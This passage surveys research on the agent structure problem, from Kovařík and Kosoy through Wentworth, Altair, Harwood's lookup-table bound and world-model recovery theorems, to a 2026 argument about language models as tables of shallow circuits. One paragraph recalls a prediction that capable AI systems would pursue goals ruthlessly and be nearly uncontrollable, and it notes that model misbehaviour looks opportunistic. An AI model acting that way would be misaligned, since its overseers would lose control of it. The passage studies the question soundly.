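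Such a colony may have an agent-like architecture. The trails record where food is, on the ground instead of in a brain, and the scouts search for food. But the trails contain no prediction of what would happen if the ants did something new. Kovařík had put ant colonies in a separate group, "multi-agent architectures", on neither side of the list.

Kovařík thought one could still ask the weaker question of whether agent-like behavior implies "some interesting physical structure" in its causal history, such as something that carries out an optimization process. Kovařík expected even this weaker implication to need extra assumptions, because a randomly generated lookup table could happen to be intelligent.

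A commenter asked what "interesting" meant, since any process that produces agent-like behavior seems interesting for that reason alone. Kovařík conceded that the word was imprecise and didn't count evolution as interesting in this case, because its physical details were incomprehensible. Kovařík wrote that a theorem would ideally provide a criterion people could check to be certain that a thing will not behave in a given way. Such a criterion would be useful for safety, but it would be hard to check if it concerned the system's distant history.

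### Whether evolution counts

MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists Vanessa Kosoy as a research associate and the winner of a prize for a "learning-theoretic" research agenda. She gave a different account in the comments on Kovařík's post, taking agency, or perhaps intelligence, to mean the ability to learn about an environment and use that knowledge toward a goal. Something that doesn't learn needs hard-coded knowledge to pursue a goal effectively, and in a complex environment that knowledge is likely to come only from a learning algorithm upstream.

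On this view, Q-learning is an agent, but the table it produces is not. Likewise, AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a sort of agent only while connected to its training loop. Kosoy counted evolution as an agent, "even if not a very powerful one", and thought an ant colony was probably a little agentic. Kovařík fully agreed, provided that "agent" was replaced with "intelligent".

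Kosoy's argument is about as close as the early discussion came to a defensible version of Garrabrant's claim. It is only about what is likely, so a lookup table that behaves like an agent by luck does not refute it. It also explains why simple environments are an exception. But Kosoy replaces Garrabrant's world model, goal and search with learning, which can be mere trial and error.

Kovařík and Kosoy disagree about the ant colony mainly because they classify evolution differently. The colony is a counterexample to Garrabrant's longer conjecture if evolution is not agent-like and the colony has no agent-like architecture of its own. Garrabrant and Kosoy preferred to treat evolution as agent-like, which avoids the counterexample but requires the world itself to serve as evolution's world model.

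That concession makes the conjecture less useful. Training, like evolution, keeps changes that work, so every trained neural network would have an agent-like architecture in its history, whether it plans or only stores responses. The conjecture would be true of all of them but would not help an engineer predict what any of them will do next. It would also come close to the circular definition that Garrabrant had warned about.

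Garrabrant's spectrum suggests a possible answer. If evolution or training can produce only limited behavior unless it first produces something that does its own searching, then sufficiently capable behavior would be evidence about the program itself, not only about the process that produced it. Nobody in these discussions argued that such a limit exists or proposed a way to measure where it lies.

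## Limits on program size and attempts at a theorem, 2022 to 2026

Garrabrant dealt with lookup tables by looking for an agent in their causal history. One can also exclude them by limiting program size, since a table that covers many situations is enormous, and then ask what the remaining programs must contain. An answer would be more useful to an engineer than a claim about causal history, because it would describe the program itself.

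### Wentworth's restatement

In September 2022 John Wentworth restated the problem, building on a version for which Thomas Kwa had offered a prize. Wentworth wanted a proof that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder.

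The word "robustly" is meant to exclude simple devices. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm without planning anything, but it would fail if a hostile civilization tried to cool the room. A commenter suggested the claim should be about thermostats that would succeed even then.

Wentworth also defined "internal". The search process must be a distinct part of the system that receives a problem or goal, returns a plan, and otherwise exchanges no information with the rest. The world model must be a distinct part that the search can consult. He would give no credit for showing that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which is all he thought the good regulator theorem showed. He would also reject a proof that assumes the world has no hidden state.

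Alex Flint objected that modelling and planning may be impossible to separate. Flint described a program that starts with a plan, repeatedly samples a few world models that fit its observations, and uses them to improve the plan a little. It never stores a best world model or a summary of its beliefs. With enough computation, it should still arrive at the same plan as a program that builds a world model first and then searches. Someone with only its machine code might be unable to tell which parts were the model and which were the planning.

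Flint's program still uses temporary world models at every step, but no distinct part of it is the world model, which is a problem for Wentworth's version of the claim. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most computationally efficient programs must have a distinct world model.

Another example from the discussion suggests why they might. A computer sends out simple robots each day, and each night it makes more of the kinds that collected the most of some resource. The computer could improve faster by training a predictor of how well any robot design would do, then searching for designs it predicts will do well. Only the faster version has a clear world model and search.

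### Altair's scheme

In 2024 Alex Altair, who had led a small team working on the problem, sketched the form a theorem might take in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The scheme has five steps:

1. Choose a varied class of environments and a class of policies. Here a policy is a particular program, so two policies can behave identically and differ inside.
2. Run every policy in every environment for a certain number of steps.
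3. Keep only the policies that perform well enough overall.
4. Discard those whose description length, the number of bits needed to write them down, is above a cap.
5. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale where an ideal agent might score 1 and a lookup table 0.

Altair used "agent structure" to mean something close to Garrabrant's tentative definition: a world model that changes as observations come in, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to pick the best result. The environments have to be varied because otherwise a simple rule may be enough to do well. If they were all mazes without loops, for example, a policy that followed the left wall would always get out.

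The fourth step removes lookup tables because they grow quickly. In the example where a program receives one bit and answers with one bit at each step, a table for ten steps has 2,046 rows, a table for twenty has 2,097,150, and a table for thirty has more than two billion. The rule "copy the latest bit" stays the same length however many steps there are.

Suppose the cap is 100,000 bits. Any ten-step table fits easily. A twenty-step table has 2,097,150 bits, more than twenty times the cap, so a program within the cap can reproduce it only if the answers follow some pattern. Very few tables have such a pattern, since there are 2^2,097,150 possible tables and fewer than 2^100,001 programs within the cap.

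Altair hoped that for policies that do well in varied environments, the pattern would involve agent structure. The cap on program size doesn't guarantee this. The program that plays perfect Nim is short but has no search. Flint's tangled program may run longer than a tidy one, but it need not take more bits to write down, so the cap would not exclude it either.

A cap on program length that is too tight rules out agents as well, because a world model and a search also take up space. Altair notes that a ten-line Python program can do only a limited amount. The cap must therefore be loose enough to allow at least one agent. It then also allows every other program of the same length, so the proof would have to show that the non-agents among them perform worse.

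Altair offers no such proof, and says the idea is not yet a conjecture because most of its terms lack definitions. Ideally, one could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure a machine learning model must have from its size, how long it had run and how well it had performed. Altair says this minimum might be zero, because some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting.

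### Harwood's bound

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, calculated how many tests it takes to rule out a lookup table. He defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input and output and finds the right output by searching through the inputs. The program may compress these entries into short codes, as long as it can tell where one code ends and the next begins.

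Suppose the table holds N input-output pairs and all 2N entries are different. If their codes have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the Kraft–McMillan inequality requires that

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−l₂ₙ) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all 2N entries.

This works like a budget in which a one-bit code uses half and a two-bit code uses a quarter, so making some codes very short forces others to be long. The total length is smallest when every entry gets an equal share, 1/(2N), which corresponds to a code of log₂(2N) bits. The table therefore needs at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits, not counting the instructions for searching and decoding.

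Harwood's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. Suppose a program of 8,000 bits seems to compute this function. A table of 412 pairs needs at least 7,982 bits, so it could fit, but a table of 413 pairs needs at least 8,004. If the program gives the right output for 413 different inputs, none of which already ends in a thousand zeros, it cannot be a table of this kind.

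A commenter pointed out that a table need not store its inputs if it converts each input into a row number. If half of the answers in the twenty-step table are 0 and half are 1, Harwood's formula gives a size of about 50 million bits, but a table that lists the answers in a fixed order needs only 2,097,150 bits.

Harwood replied that the bound applied to programs that are only tables, and that a smaller program must have captured something nontrivial about the function. For instance, a program might find the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square. The reply works for this example because the function depends only on the last digit. It doesn't work for a table with numbered rows, because the same numbering can be used for any function. But such a table grows with the number of situations it covers, so a size cap would eventually exclude it too.

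Other commenters objected that most real programs mix tables with computation, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood agreed that mixtures exist but thought the distinction still helps with prediction. If there are more possible inputs than rows, a table must fail on some of them, while a program that really computes the function will not.

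A program that isn't a table isn't necessarily an agent, though. The program that adds a thousand zeros passes Harwood's test but has no goal, world model or search.

### Recovering a world model from behavior

Since 2025 several researchers have proved theorems about the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues showed in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment behaves.

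They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent receives its goals as instructions and does not act randomly. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

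Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability p, and someone wants to learn p from the robot's choices. They give it a goal it can meet either by turning left first and then opening the door at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or by turning right first and then opening it more than 30 times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome it is betting on. By repeating the test with 31, 32 and so on, they can find the number at which the robot switches from right to left, which will be near 100p if the robot is competent. The same method works for every state and action.

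Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is one half and the robot succeeds only half as often as it could, goals with 101 subgoals are enough to estimate p to within 0.1, and goals with 10,001 subgoals to within 0.01. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at about the predicted rate as the goals got longer, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

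This result covers the world model in Garrabrant's definition, but only as something inferred from behavior. The method would extract the same model from a planner and from a table of the planner's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent receives its goal as an instruction, and the proof doesn't involve search. The result also falls short of what Wentworth asked for, because it concerns only behavior and assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

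*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed that last assumption and allowed the agent to act randomly. A random agent's failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options every time. It would then achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

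Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. In the proof, the best policy makes an informed first choice and then moves at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about its world. Cifuentes leaves open what one could recover in that case.

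*What Capable Agents Must Know* comes closer to internal structure, because one of its theorems is about memory. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history of observations and a 10% chance after another, and the agent must bet on whether it will happen. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it will win half of its bets on average, whatever it does. An agent that remembers the difference can win 90%. To perform well, an agent must therefore distinguish in memory between histories that call for different confident bets. But a table with a row for every history would meet this requirement, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to search.

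Other results measure how much information a policy holds about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives n log m bits for an optimal policy, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A table that lists one action for each state takes the same number of bits, so the quantity cannot be used to tell the table from a planner.

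Ruffini's result, which links good regulation to information shared between the regulator and the world, has the same limitation. By "internal model" he means only that knowing the regulator would shorten the shortest description of the world, not that the regulator contains a working copy of it. Like Altair's cap, his argument disfavors long tables, but it makes them unlikely rather than forbidden, because it starts by treating each extra bit in a program's length as halving the program's probability.

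### Language models as tables of circuits

In March 2026 a writer on the discussion site LessWrong cited Garrabrant and Altair and argued that large language models behave capably without any apparent agent structure. In 2019 the writer would have predicted that systems with these abilities would pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost uncontrollable, but the models mostly do not behave that way.

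The writer explained this by comparing a language model to a giant lookup table that contains small circuits instead of answers. A circuit is a piece of the network's computation that does some narrow job. Circuits are shallow, meaning they take few sequential steps, because the network produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Many circuits can share the same neurons and pass results to one another. The writer's "extremely speculative" guess was that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

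Such a model is not a lookup table in Garrabrant's sense. Harwood had already noted that people could give a language model more different sentences than it can store. The writer's claim is really that a large collection of narrow procedures can do what people expected to require a world model and a search. The evidence is mostly impressions, such as that models often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and that their misbehavior looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

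The writer also thought that models have trouble carrying a train of thought from one token to the next, because a token holds only about ten bits. Commenters replied that this overlooks attention, which gives a model access to the results of its internal computations at earlier tokens as well as to the tokens themselves. If an early layer computes a result at one token, later layers can use it at every following token, even if it never appears in the text. The number of layers limits how long such a chain can be, but the chain can carry far more than ten bits.

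Models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which allows many more steps in sequence. The writer admitted that this complicated the argument. A commenter added that the behavior of the whole system may be very different in kind from that of its circuits. This seems right, since a chess program can plan even though it consists of simple instructions that do not plan individually.

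There is some direct evidence of planning inside models. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computations of a Claude model as it wrote rhyming verse, and found that it chose the rhyming word first and then wrote a line ending in it. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it reached Austin. Choosing an end point and working toward it is planning on a small scale, although shallow circuits could carry out chains this short.

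Researchers still disagree about whether language models have world models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that agents built on language models often have parts of a world model scattered among the prompts, the model's parameters, the tools and the surrounding code, where they are hard to inspect. Flint warned of a similar difficulty in 2022. But some of these agents keep the parts separate. One of them, SimuRA, uses a language model to simulate the results of several possible actions before it acts, so the whole system fits Garrabrant's tentative definition well, whether or not the language model inside it is a collection of shallow circuits.
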